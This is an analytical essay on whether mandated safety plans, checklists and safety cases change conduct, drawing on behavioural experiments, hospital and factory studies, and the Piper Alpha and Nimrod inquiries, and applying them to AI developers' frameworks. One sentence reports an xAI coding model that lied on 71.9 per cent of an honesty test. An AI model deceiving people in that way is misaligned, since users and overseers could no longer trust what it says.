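People may behave selfishly because they care little about fairness, or because they expect others to treat them unfairly. Gerlach tried to separate these explanations in an online experiment with 165 students at a British university, 42 of whom studied economics. A proposer received £12 and offered part of it to a receiver. A judge, who had £7, could accept the division or give up £2 to divide the £12 differently. Everyone played all three roles, and said beforehand what offer they expected to receive.

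| | Economics | Arts | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer made | £2.83 | £4.75 | £4.79 |
| Average offer expected | £2.88 | £4.21 | £3.98 |
| Average offer considered fair | £5.06 | £5.27 | £5.32 |
| Mentioned fairness when explaining their offer | 48% | 67% | 59% |
| Overruled an offer they considered unfair | 16% | 48% | 60% |

Economics students had much the same idea of a fair offer as everyone else, but expected to receive less and offered less. Gerlach estimates that their lower expectations account for about 53 per cent of the difference in offers. He found no significant difference between economics students and the others in how often they mentioned fairness, though with only 42 economics students he could easily have missed a real one.

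The average offer across all 165 students works out at about £4.28. Economics students expected £2.88, which was about £1.40 too low for the whole group but almost exactly right for other economics students. If they had played only among themselves, their low opinion of people would have looked accurate. A self-fulfilling belief would produce this pattern, but so would selfish people assuming that everyone resembled them. Gerlach tried to make the second explanation less likely by asking about expectations before offers, but concedes that some students may have settled on their own offer as soon as they read the instructions.

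He also cannot tell whether economics courses teach this scepticism or sceptical people choose economics. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same students over several years alongside a comparison group.

The judges' decisions matter for any rule that depends on colleagues to enforce it. Economics students rarely gave up £2 to correct a division they themselves thought unfair. An engineer who sees a colleague skip a safety test faces a similar choice, since objecting will take time and lose her goodwill. If she thinks everyone skips safety steps, she may decide that objecting isn't worth it.

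### How strong is the case for induced self-interest?

The philosopher Charles Lowe calls the suspected effect of economics on conduct "induced self-interest". In *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (Lowe, 2018), he counts it as self-fulfilling in roughly MacKenzie's Barnesian sense, which requires only that conduct move closer to a description. A strict theory of free riding predicts that people will contribute nothing to a common pot. Lowe imagines an experiment in which people who hear this prediction contribute 20 per cent and everyone else about 50 per cent. The prediction is still false, and a total of exactly zero is still extremely unlikely, but the people who heard the prediction have moved more than halfway towards it.

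To show such a shift among real economics students, researchers must establish how the students would have behaved without studying economics. Lowe notes that some studies attribute the difference to selection and others to learning. Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton used this evidence to argue that theories change social norms, but Lowe quotes their 2005 acknowledgment that no study had reported testing whether economics courses change conduct by changing students' belief in self-interest. Gerlach has since tested the link between beliefs and conduct, but not the one between courses and beliefs.

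It is also unclear which description of people would be responsible. An economics course contains many models, and teachers often present self-interest as a simplification rather than a fact about people. From the same lectures, a student might learn that people are selfish, that selfishness is sensible, or only that assuming selfishness simplifies the math. There is good evidence from laboratory games that economics students behave more selfishly than others. Their training may plausibly cause this difference, but nobody has shown this convincingly.

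### When the principal sets a minimum

A regulator may treat developers as principal-agent theory recommends, even if it does not teach them the theory. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested how such treatment affects an agent. In their game, a principal could set a minimum before the agent chose how much to do for the principal. A purely selfish agent would do only the minimum, or nothing if there was none, so a principal who expects selfishness should set one.

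Most agents did less when the principal imposed a minimum. When asked, most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. *Distrust* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2004), an earlier draft, reports that most principals set no minimum, and that these principals got more work on average than those who did.

The principal's earnings did not fall steadily as control increased, because a weak minimum can do worse than either a strict one or none at all. In an invented example, six of ten agents would freely do 30 units of work and the other four would do none, for an average of 18. A minimum of 5 offends the willing six, who now do 15 each, and raises the other four to 5, so the average falls to 11. A minimum of 20 also offends the six, but it keeps them at 20 and raises the other four to 20, so the average rises to 20.

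Researchers who later repeated Falk and Kosfeld's experiment got largely conflicting results. The hidden costs of control were mostly small, and principals and agents ended up trusting each other little. Yet when the same participants answered Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire about imaginary jobs, they disliked control much as the original respondents had. When the researchers then ran the game with 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they chose, the hidden costs outweighed the benefits of control. The original finding may therefore overstate how strongly people react to distrust when their own earnings are at stake, as they are for anyone who holds shares in an AI company.

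How a principal introduces a minimum also seems to matter. In other versions of the game, a minimum that both sides had agreed on often did not reduce effort, and the negative effect on effort disappeared when the minimum bound both parties.

### A fine for late parents

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a field experiment at private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. Six centres introduced a fine and four served as controls, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary of the study. The fine was 10 shekels per child for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Gneezy and Rustichini's 1998 draft describes four weeks of counting late parents, followed by twelve weeks with the fine.

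Parents were late to collect their children significantly more often when day-care centres fined them for it, and lateness did not fall when the centres removed the fine. Because Gneezy and Rustichini introduced the fine themselves and had a control group, their study is better evidence of cause and effect than any comparison of economics students with others. However, they tested the fine at only six centres in one city, which is a small sample.

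The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned her time into something they could buy. Parents may instead not have known what would happen if they were often late; the centre might have asked them to leave, for example. The fine showed them that the consequence was only 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the fine ended. Any penalty might weaken the motive to behave well if guilt was the reason, but if parents were responding to information, the fine failed because it was smaller than the penalty they had feared, and a large one could still have worked.

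*Is a Fine Still a Price?* tested the design using written scenarios with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Scenarios make it easy to vary the details of the fine, but the choices are hypothetical, and no teacher has to wait for a late parent. Replications of Falk and Kosfeld's game give reason for caution, because participants reacted to control differently when the stakes were imaginary.

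### The argument that AI developers are ordinary profit-maximisers

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that outsiders should treat leading AI developers like any other company that maximises profit. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training a leading model costs so much that only large technology companies and big investors can pay for it.
2. These funders want the highest possible return, and can take computing power and staff away from a company that disappoints them.
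3. A company that gives up profit for safety will therefore fall behind, and a less cautious one will take its place.
4. Safe products often sell well, but outside constraints are expensive, so companies will resist them or shape them to their own advantage.
5. A company can abandon its own safety framework when it becomes inconvenient, because nobody outside can enforce it.

Hermle and Leicht conclude that outsiders should expect companies to choose profit over long-term safety and should look to independent legislation for protection.

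Few people dispute that training is expensive, but the power of funders is harder to assess. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, Microsoft came close to taking over much of the company's staff and computing power, and the board soon gave way. But investors also put billions into OpenAI while it still capped their returns, and into Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation.

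Whether cautious companies will fall behind depends on how fierce the competition is. A company with loyal customers can afford some unprofitable choices, especially if the managers of rival companies share its worries. An accident could also drive away a developer's customers and employees, in which case caution may be the profitable policy. The claim that nobody can enforce a framework is weaker than it was in 2024, since California now requires large developers to comply with theirs.

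The argument itself includes a self-fulfilling effect. If investors fund only companies that seem to be maximising profit, the companies that survive will be those that already maximise profit or have learned to. Funding would produce this effect even if nobody at a company felt distrusted. None of the experiments described above tests anything similar, so their results don't affect the argument's claims about investors and competition.

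The experiments bear on Hermle and Leicht's unstated premise that a regulator loses little by treating a careful company as a profit-maximiser. Without that premise, someone could accept that most developers put profit first and still prefer a gentler approach, to preserve whatever care they take.

### Could regulation weaken voluntary care?

An engineer at an AI company might show voluntary care by running an extra test because an early result bothers her. Suppose a regulator who assumes the worst then issues a list of compulsory tests. If the engineer reacts like the agents in Falk and Kosfeld's original game, she will run only the tests on the list. But the regulator deals mainly with the company's lawyers, so the engineer may never feel accused. She may even welcome the list, because a product manager can no longer tell her that the tests are optional.

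A fine could have the same effect as in Haifa if managers come to see a breach as something the company can pay for. The maximum penalty under the Californian law is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company with billions in revenue. Some managers may have feared much worse from an angry public or a hostile legislature. However, a parent who had paid 10 shekels could consider the matter closed, while a company that breaks its framework may still face those consequences after paying the fine.

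Treating developers as self-interested could lower or raise managers' expectations of their rivals. If critics and regulators keep saying that every developer puts profit first, a manager may expect her rivals to release unsafe models and see no point in holding back her own. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". He may have been right about his competitors. But effective monitoring would give managers a reason to expect better of their rivals, and Gerlach's evidence suggests that people who expect better of others behave better themselves.

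Nobody has tested any of this on AI developers. In the experiments, individuals made simple choices and gained or lost very little. A decision to release a model involves many people, some of whom own shares worth more than they could otherwise earn in a lifetime.

Supporters of strict monitoring can reply that developers already are profit-maximisers. In one of Gallagher's examples, xAI adopted a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a standard honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and said the rule did not apply to coding models. Outsiders were hardly monitoring xAI then, so heavy-handed regulation cannot have destroyed its voluntary care. Gallagher draws on the Midas Project, a group that looks for broken commitments, so her cases show that companies break their rules but not how often.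 They are also weak evidence of how much care remains among the companies' employees.

That remaining care determines how much a regulator has to lose. If Hermle and Leicht are right, little of it exists at the level where companies make decisions, and even a clumsy minimum standard will do more good than harm. If they are wrong, a weak minimum is the worst choice, as in the example of the ten agents. The experiments with agreed minimums suggest that companies might respond better to rules they helped to write. Hermle and Leicht object that companies will propose rules they can easily satisfy, which are likely to be weak.

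Anthropic's response to the Californian law somewhat supports their worry. According to Gallagher, the company wrote a separate, much thinner document for legal compliance instead of submitting its detailed voluntary policy, and this document attached no binding safeguards to its risk levels. But a company could do this without resenting the regulator, because vague commitments are harder to violate than precise ones.

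## Comparison studies of required safety plans and checklists

Many hospitals and factories have adopted written safety procedures, so researchers can compare adopters with non-adopters, or the same organisations before and after adoption. Unlike laboratory games, these comparisons involve whole organisations and serious harm. But researchers did not choose which organisations adopted a procedure, so codification and selection are harder to rule out.

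### A surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items for a surgical team to complete together, such as confirming who the patient is and where the surgeon will cut. Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared results at eight hospitals in eight cities before and after the hospitals introduced the checklist, and found that the rate of death in hospital fell by almost half. The WHO estimated that the checklist could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme within weeks of the study's publication.

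From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied the 101 hospitals with usable data. It compared three months of operations from shortly before each hospital introduced the checklist with three months from shortly after, over 215,000 operations in all. It adjusted for differences in patients' age, health and type of surgery.

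| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Complications, eight hospitals | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Deaths, Ontario, all operations | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Deaths, Ontario, inpatients only | 1.71% | 1.58% |
| Deaths, Ontario, emergency operations only | 4.51% | 4.12% |
| Complications, Ontario, all operations | 3.86% | 3.82% |

None of the Ontario changes in the table is statistically significant. Ontario's overall death rate was low to begin with, partly because 61 per cent of the operations did not involve a hospital stay, so the checklist had fewer deaths to prevent. But this cannot explain the whole gap, because the death rate among Ontario's inpatients barely fell, even though it started slightly higher than the rate in the eight hospitals.

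### Why did Ontario see so little change?

One explanation is that Ontario's surgical teams filled in the form without doing the checks properly. After June 2010, hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations, but they supplied these figures themselves, and the province did not require them to train their teams first. Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted the figures in an editorial described in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014). If he was right, much of Ontario's compliance was symbolic adoption.

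Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams completed the whole checklist in only 39 per cent of operations after it became compulsory. Compared with earlier patients, the odds of death were 77 per cent lower for patients whose team completed the whole checklist, and no lower for those whose team completed only part of it. The checklist may not have caused this difference, because a team may skip items when a patient is bleeding to death. Completed checklists would then be associated with fewer deaths even if they had no effect.

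Hospitals with better training do not reliably reproduce the original result either. Most of the studies that matched it combined the checklist with extensive team training. But Tillman and colleagues (2013), included in the review *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, studied an American programme with training, monitoring and coaching. The death rate went from 0.9 to 1.0 per cent, although infections after colorectal surgery fell by half. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals had used a special programme or education to introduce the checklist.

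Another possibility is that the checklist saved lives in Ontario but the study was too small to confirm it. Urbach and colleagues argue that 215,000 operations were enough to detect an effect as large as the one Haynes and colleagues found. There could still have been a smaller benefit, since their 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise. If the observed fall in the death rate from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent was real and the checklist caused it, the checklist prevented about 64 deaths in three months.

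Finally, the checklist may do very little, and something else may have improved results in the eight hospitals. Staff knew they were being studied, and people often work more carefully when watched (the Hawthorne effect). The study also had no comparison group, so other changes could have lowered the death rate. Selective publication can also bias the evidence. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist and three had significantly more. If only the six had published their results, the checklist would have looked like a success.

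Evidence from Scotland suggests that surgical checklists can help. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that Ramsay and colleagues (2019) examined admissions to every acute hospital in Scotland from 2000 to 2014 and found that the checklist was associated with a 36.6 per cent relative fall in deaths among surgical patients. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals is a less likely explanation. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, and other parts of that programme may have helped surgical patients.

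The Ontario results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that requiring a checklist halves deaths, but a modest benefit remains possible. They are weaker evidence on whether the checklist changed how surgical teams work, because Urbach and colleagues measured patient outcomes and did not observe operations. Teams may have carried out every check conscientiously and found few errors to correct. In that case the checklist would have had a self-fulfilling effect on their conduct while saving few lives. A safety framework could likewise change how an AI company makes launch decisions without making its models much safer.

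### Factories that had to write a plan

Some American states required factories to write plans for preventing pollution but did not require them to carry the plans out. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) applies the term in its title to measures that try to change how a company manages a risk instead of prescribing a technology or a level of performance. Laws that require AI developers to write safety frameworks take a similar approach, although California also requires developers to follow them.

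*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared manufacturing plants subject to such regulations with plants that were not. The total weight of toxic chemicals released fell more at regulated plants. These plants were also more likely to practise source reduction, which means changing a process so that it produces less waste.

A plan can save a factory money even if nobody has to follow it. Suppose a manager has to list every place where solvent escapes, and discovers that a $20,000 lid would save $30,000 worth of solvent a year. She will probably buy the lid even if the law doesn't require it. Similarly, an AI developer writing a framework might discover that a rival could easily steal its models, and fix the problem in its own interest. But writing the framework does not make it less expensive to delay a profitable launch. Bennear's result is therefore more encouraging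 for safeguards that pay for themselves than for a framework's most expensive commitments.

She measures pollution with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories report their own releases. A law that makes managers study their waste might lead them to report more of it, while a manager who wants to look good might report less. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on pollution-prevention plans, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. The total weight of a factory's releases can also fall while the harm grows, if the factory replaces a large amount of a mildly toxic chemical with a small amount of a very toxic one. States that pass planning laws may also differ from other states in ways that reduce pollution, such as having more active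 environmental groups.

Even if the laws caused the whole improvement, a factory may have cut its pollution without following its plan. Planning may have prompted its managers to find savings that were not in the plan. In that case, planning would have reshaped the factory's behavior without a self-fulfilling effect.

### Members and non-members of Responsible Care

The American chemical industry created a safety programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, had to adopt it. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the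 association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association did not require outside checks of these reports, and it had expelled no member for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compares members with other chemical companies, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies. About 130 of these companies were members in 1990, and about 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted emissions by toxicity and measured how far each factory's emissions were above or below the level predicted from its size and type of production.

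When Responsible Care began, the association's members were dirtier than comparable companies. They were also larger, better known and more concentrated in polluting kinds of production. Selection therefore favoured the worse performers, perhaps because companies with poor records had more to gain from the association's protection. However, most members in 1990 had not chosen Responsible Care separately from membership, so their records are better evidence of which companies join a trade association than of which ones want a safety code.

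Members improved no faster than non-members, and may have improved more slowly. In one company-level analysis, the yearly improvement in non-members' emissions was about 11 percentage points larger after 1990 than before, compared with about 2 points for members. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have helped non-members more, by directing public attention towards them.

They are cautious about concluding that membership slowed improvement. When they controlled for fixed differences between companies, members still had a lower rate of relative improvement, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This method can detect an effect only through companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. Emissions data also leave out much of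 what the codes covered, such as preparing for accidents and advising customers. Still, none of the analyses found a benefit, so it is hard to argue that the codes substantially reduced pollution at the companies that adopted them.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the safety body of the American nuclear industry. The institute twice disclosed its assessment of a company to the federal regulator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Rees, who studied the institute, considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and regulation limited competition between them. AI developers are similarly few but compete much more fiercely, so the threat of a shutdown might be less effective.

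The chemical industry later strengthened its programme. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the criticism by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new compulsory security programme included outside verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on impartial compliance checks and on either pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

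### Which organisations keep their commitments?

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, compared American industrial sites that were subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, and had promised to police themselves. Sites were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors, and when they had made the promises without an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through.

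The finding that an explicit threat was associated with less follow-through is compatible with King and Lenox's argument that self-regulation needs sanctions. A company that signs a commitment only to escape punishment may lose interest once the threat has passed, whereas continued inspection gives it a reason to keep the commitment. Selection could also explain the pattern, because sites that volunteer without a threat may already be more willing to change.

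The result about poor records is discouraging for AI because it suggests that frameworks will have the least effect on the developers most likely to ignore them. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on an organisation's existing sense of obligation but cannot replace enforcement.

### Inspection, sanctions and local ownership in AI

Outside inspection is the best-supported condition for a written policy to change conduct. Short and Toffel found that companies followed through more where regulators watched closely, while Responsible Care, which had no outside checks, showed no visible benefit. AI developers meet this condition only in part. Outsiders test some models, but they often depend on the developer for access and for information about how it made its launch decision. There is also no public register of AI companies' dangerous-capability tests comparable to the one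 for toxic releases. King and Lenox needed the toxic-release register to discover that Responsible Care's members were improving no faster than other companies.

California's fines for breaking a framework are small for these companies, and an AI trade association could not easily add stronger penalties. King and Lenox point out that competition law often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a shared code. Customers, insurers and public authorities are freer to punish a breach if they learn of it.

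The evidence for local ownership, meaning that the people who must follow a policy helped to shape it, is weaker. South Carolina tried to build it into a voluntary checklist programme by having each participating hospital form a team of clinicians and executives to lead the work (Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination and Implementation*). However, hospitals willing to do this may already have been better run. In Ontario, Urbach and colleagues treated early adoption as a sign of enthusiasm and found that early adopters did no better than late ones.

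AI developers seem to meet this condition because they wrote their own frameworks. But a safety team that wrote the framework does not need persuading, and the managers who set launch dates may have had little part in writing it, so it is worth including executives, as South Carolina did. Developers that adopted frameworks before any law required them might also be more likely to keep their commitments, if Short and Toffel's result applies to AI.

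### From thousands of factories to a dozen companies

The hospital and factory studies are strong because they have large samples, which a study of a dozen AI companies could not have. Suppose that six of twelve developers had adopted a framework and six had not, and that each then built a dangerous model. Five of the adopters delay its release, but only two of the others do. This apparently large effect could be due to chance. If the same seven companies would have delayed anyway, a random choice of six adopters would include at least five of them about one time in eight. Real adopters are also not chosen at random, which further weakens the comparison.

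AI developers also affect one another far more than hospitals do. A developer may release a model early because a rival did. Developers without a framework may also hire staff from those with one and copy their tests. A comparison of the two groups would then understate the effect of frameworks, because the developers without one would have adopted some of the same practices.

Outcomes are also hard to measure. Hospitals can count deaths and factories can measure emissions, but the disasters that AI frameworks are meant to prevent are rare and may never have happened, so several years without one provide little evidence about whether a framework works. Researchers can study launch decisions instead, but each model is new and each framework defines danger differently, so two delayed launches may have much less in common than thousands of hip replacements do.

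The size of an effect in these studies is therefore a poor guide to its size in AI. Deaths halved in eight hospitals and toxic releases fell across many factories, but neither result implies a similar reduction in reckless AI launches. The reasons for success and failure apply better to AI because they depend on incentives that AI companies share. Managers in any industry find it easier to adopt a cheap improvement than an expensive one, and easier to report full compliance when nobody checks. Whether those incentives prevail at a particular developer depends on how it makes decisions, and finding that out requires evidence from inside the company.

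## Safety cases: accident inquiries and early use in AI

Accident investigators read an organisation's internal papers and question the people who wrote them, so they can trace how staff used or ignored a safety document in the years before a disaster, which was not possible in the hospital and factory studies. The inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform led the British government to require safety cases offshore. The inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft examined a safety case that had failed.

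### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments. An engineer builds one from claims, which are statements that could turn out to be false, and evidence, such as test results and maintenance records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claims. A large claim usually rests on several smaller ones.

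Take an invented aircraft in which a duct of very hot air runs through a compartment that also contains fuel pipes. Part of its safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The chance of a fire in the compartment is below 1 in 50,000 per flight |
| Argument | A fire starts only if leaking fuel meets bare hot metal, and the two faults are independent |
| First supporting claim | Fuel leaks into the compartment on at most 1 flight in 1,000 |
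| Evidence | Ten years of maintenance records |
| Second supporting claim | Part of the duct lacks insulation on at most 1 flight in 100 |
| Evidence | Inspection records for the insulation |

If the faults are independent, they coincide on at most 1 flight in 100,000, which is within the limit. But if the designers left a gap in the insulation at a bend where inspectors never look, bare metal is exposed on every flight, and the chance of a fire could be as high as 1 in 1,000, fifty times the risk that the main claim allows. Checking the multiplication would not reveal this error, so somebody has to look inside the compartment.

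Managers can make some claims in a safety case come true after writing them down, as they can with a safety framework. They can ensure that "technicians replace damaged insulation before the next flight", for example, but no maintenance schedule can make the duct too cool to ignite fuel.

### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Fuel escaped and exploded, and the fires that followed killed 167 people. The platform had a written permit system for telling each shift which equipment was out of use. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found in 1990 that staff routinely did not follow it.

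Cullen recommended that every operator submit a safety case, and that no platform run unless the regulator had accepted it. Earlier rules had mostly specified what equipment to install, whereas a safety case required an operator to identify the hazards of its own platform and show how it controlled them. For example, the operator had to show that workers could shelter from a fire long enough to escape, because many of Piper Alpha's dead had been waiting in living quarters that filled with smoke. Regulations made in 1992 put the scheme into law. By then the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, had taken over offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for promoting oil production.

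The regime combined two conditions from the factory studies, since operators wrote their own documents and outsiders inspected them. Operators produced new analyses, and some altered their platforms as a result. It is much harder to show that the safety cases made accidents rarer. The regulator began keeping detailed records of oil and gas leaks in October 1992, on Cullen's recommendation. Reported leaks fell over the following two decades, but there is no comparable earlier figure. Other reforms came at about the same time. From 1989, for instance, operators had to fit emergency valves to pipelines, because gas from neighbouring platforms had fed the fire on Piper Alpha.

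Britain has had no offshore disaster on that scale since, but such disasters were always rare. If they happened on average once every 20 years, the chance of going 33 years without one by luck would be about 19 per cent.

Inspections show more directly how operators behave. Between 2004 and 2007 the Health and Safety Executive inspected nearly 100 offshore installations, all of which needed an accepted safety case to operate, and found that operators had let safety-critical equipment deteriorate on many of them. An operator could evidently have its safety case accepted while neglecting the maintenance that the case relied on, at least until an inspection.

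### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

The Royal Air Force had flown Nimrod patrol aircraft since 1969. On 2 September 2006, one of them, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The government appointed a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) explained to a nuclear industry audience that the fire began when fuel leaked onto hot pipes. It broke out in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

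The Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, drew it up with the ministry's Nimrod project team, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's extract from *The Nimrod Review*. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, a figure the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* takes from Haddon-Cave.

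BAE's staff listed the aircraft's hazards and were supposed to assess each one, but they left 40 per cent "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", according to the executive summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Haddon-Cave found that BAE did not disclose these proportions when it presented the work to the ministry as complete in 2004. QinetiQ supported signing off the work without reading BAE's reports. The project team then rated the outstanding hazards itself and classed the risk of fire from the hot-air duct as tolerable.

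The hazard that destroyed XV230 was therefore already on the list, but its estimated likelihood was wrong. The people who made that estimate also had a recent warning, because a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, in 2004. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* includes that incident among the missed signals.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believe an aircraft is safe have little reason to follow up open hazards, and advisers who share that belief have little reason to read the reports. They finish the document because someone requires it. Haddon-Cave judged that the task became a paperwork exercise, and Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* quotes his description of the result as "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

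The Nimrod's 30 years of flying were some evidence of its safety, but weaker evidence than they seemed. If a fleet has had no fires in n flights, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that the risk of fire per flight is below about 3/n. For a hypothetical fleet with 12,000 flights, that limit is 1 in 4,000. If only 600 of those flights involved refuelling in the air, the limit for such flights is 1 in 200. Risktec dates the Nimrod's design flaws to 1969, 1979 and 1989, when engineers fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air, so the aircraft of 2005 had not been flying in that form for 30 years.

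Complacency may not have been the only cause. According to chapter 13 of *The Nimrod Review*, the ministry's support organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20 per cent in five years, and a review team had warned in 1998 of low staffing and declining experience. In his speech to the *Piper 25* Oil & Gas UK conference, Haddon-Cave also listed reorganisation and funding cuts among the causes. Overstretched staff might have left the same hazards open even if they had doubted that the aircraft was safe.

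He concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. This is plausible, because any inspector could have seen the duct and the fuel pipes. However, he knew where the fire had started, whereas the original assessors had to pick that hazard out of a long list.

In the terms used for safety frameworks, the Nimrod case looks most like symbolic adoption. Managers obtained the document but missed the chance to remove the danger, and the aircraft flew as before. The safety case would have been self-defeating, which is a more serious fault, if it had made the danger worse, for example by leading technicians to stop checking the duct because it classed the risk as tolerable.

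### Arguing for safety or looking for danger

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that the problem comes partly from the task of arguing that a system is safe. Because of confirmation bias, people given that task tend to look for evidence that the system is safe and discount evidence that it isn't. Leveson wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. An engineer doing that would see finding the ruptured duct on XV227 as a success, while someone close to finishing a safety case might see it as a delay.

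Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases". He wanted them to be short and written by the organisation itself rather than bought from a contractor.

Advocates of safety cases reply that the method already includes a search for danger. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, hold that "defeaters" long ago addressed the criticism. A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false, which whoever writes the safety case must record and then answer. In the invented example, "nobody has inspected the insulation at the bend" would be a defeater for the second supporting claim. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West also stress that a proper case includes established methods of hazard analysis, such as working backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults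 that could cause it.

Defeaters help a team that has failed to think of a danger more than one that has thought of it and dismissed it, as the Nimrod team did. That team listed the hot duct as a hazard, which is close to recording a defeater, but closed the matter with a bad estimate. Recording the doubt would have worked only if the person with the power to close it had wanted to know the answer, or if an independent reader had checked the reasoning. The reply therefore answers Leveson's objection to the method but not her worry about the people who use it.

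In 2019, Andrew Rae and David Provan, safety researchers at Griffith University in Australia, offered another way to describe such failures. They distinguish safety work, which is activity carried out in the name of safety, from the safety of work, which is whether the job is actually free from harm. An audit or a risk assessment is safety work whether or not it prevents an injury. Organisations may keep doing safety work because it reassures customers and regulators, or because it lets staff feel that the organisation takes safety seriously.

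Symbolic adoption suggests that someone keeps up a display while knowing that nothing has changed, but Rae and Provan's distinction also covers sincere effort. Engineers may spend four years filling in hazard sheets and believe that they are making an aircraft safer. Similarly, an AI company could employ a large, conscientious safety-case team whose documents never change a training run. Counting pages or staff would not reveal the problem, because these counts measure only the amount of safety work.

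### One bad safety case or many?

An accident inquiry can establish how a failure came about. The Nimrod papers show how a prior belief led to unassessed hazards, an unread report and a false rating. A duty to write a safety case therefore does not guarantee that people will examine the system.

But public inquiries follow disasters, so if ten organisations find and remove a fatal flaw while writing their safety cases, they will have no accident and no inquiry. Another ten might write worthless safety cases and also avoid an inquiry through luck. A collection of inquiries could therefore make safety cases look worse than they are, because it omits the successes, or better than they are, because it omits the worthless cases that were not followed by an accident.

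Aerossurance reports that Haddon-Cave also looked beyond the Nimrod and found problems such as bureaucratic length in "a significant proportion" of the ministry's safety cases. This is evidence that the faults were not unique to one team, but it does not give a rate for the ministry, let alone for industries with a stronger regulator. A safety case can also be far too long and still contain a correct warning.

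### What AI developers and governments have produced

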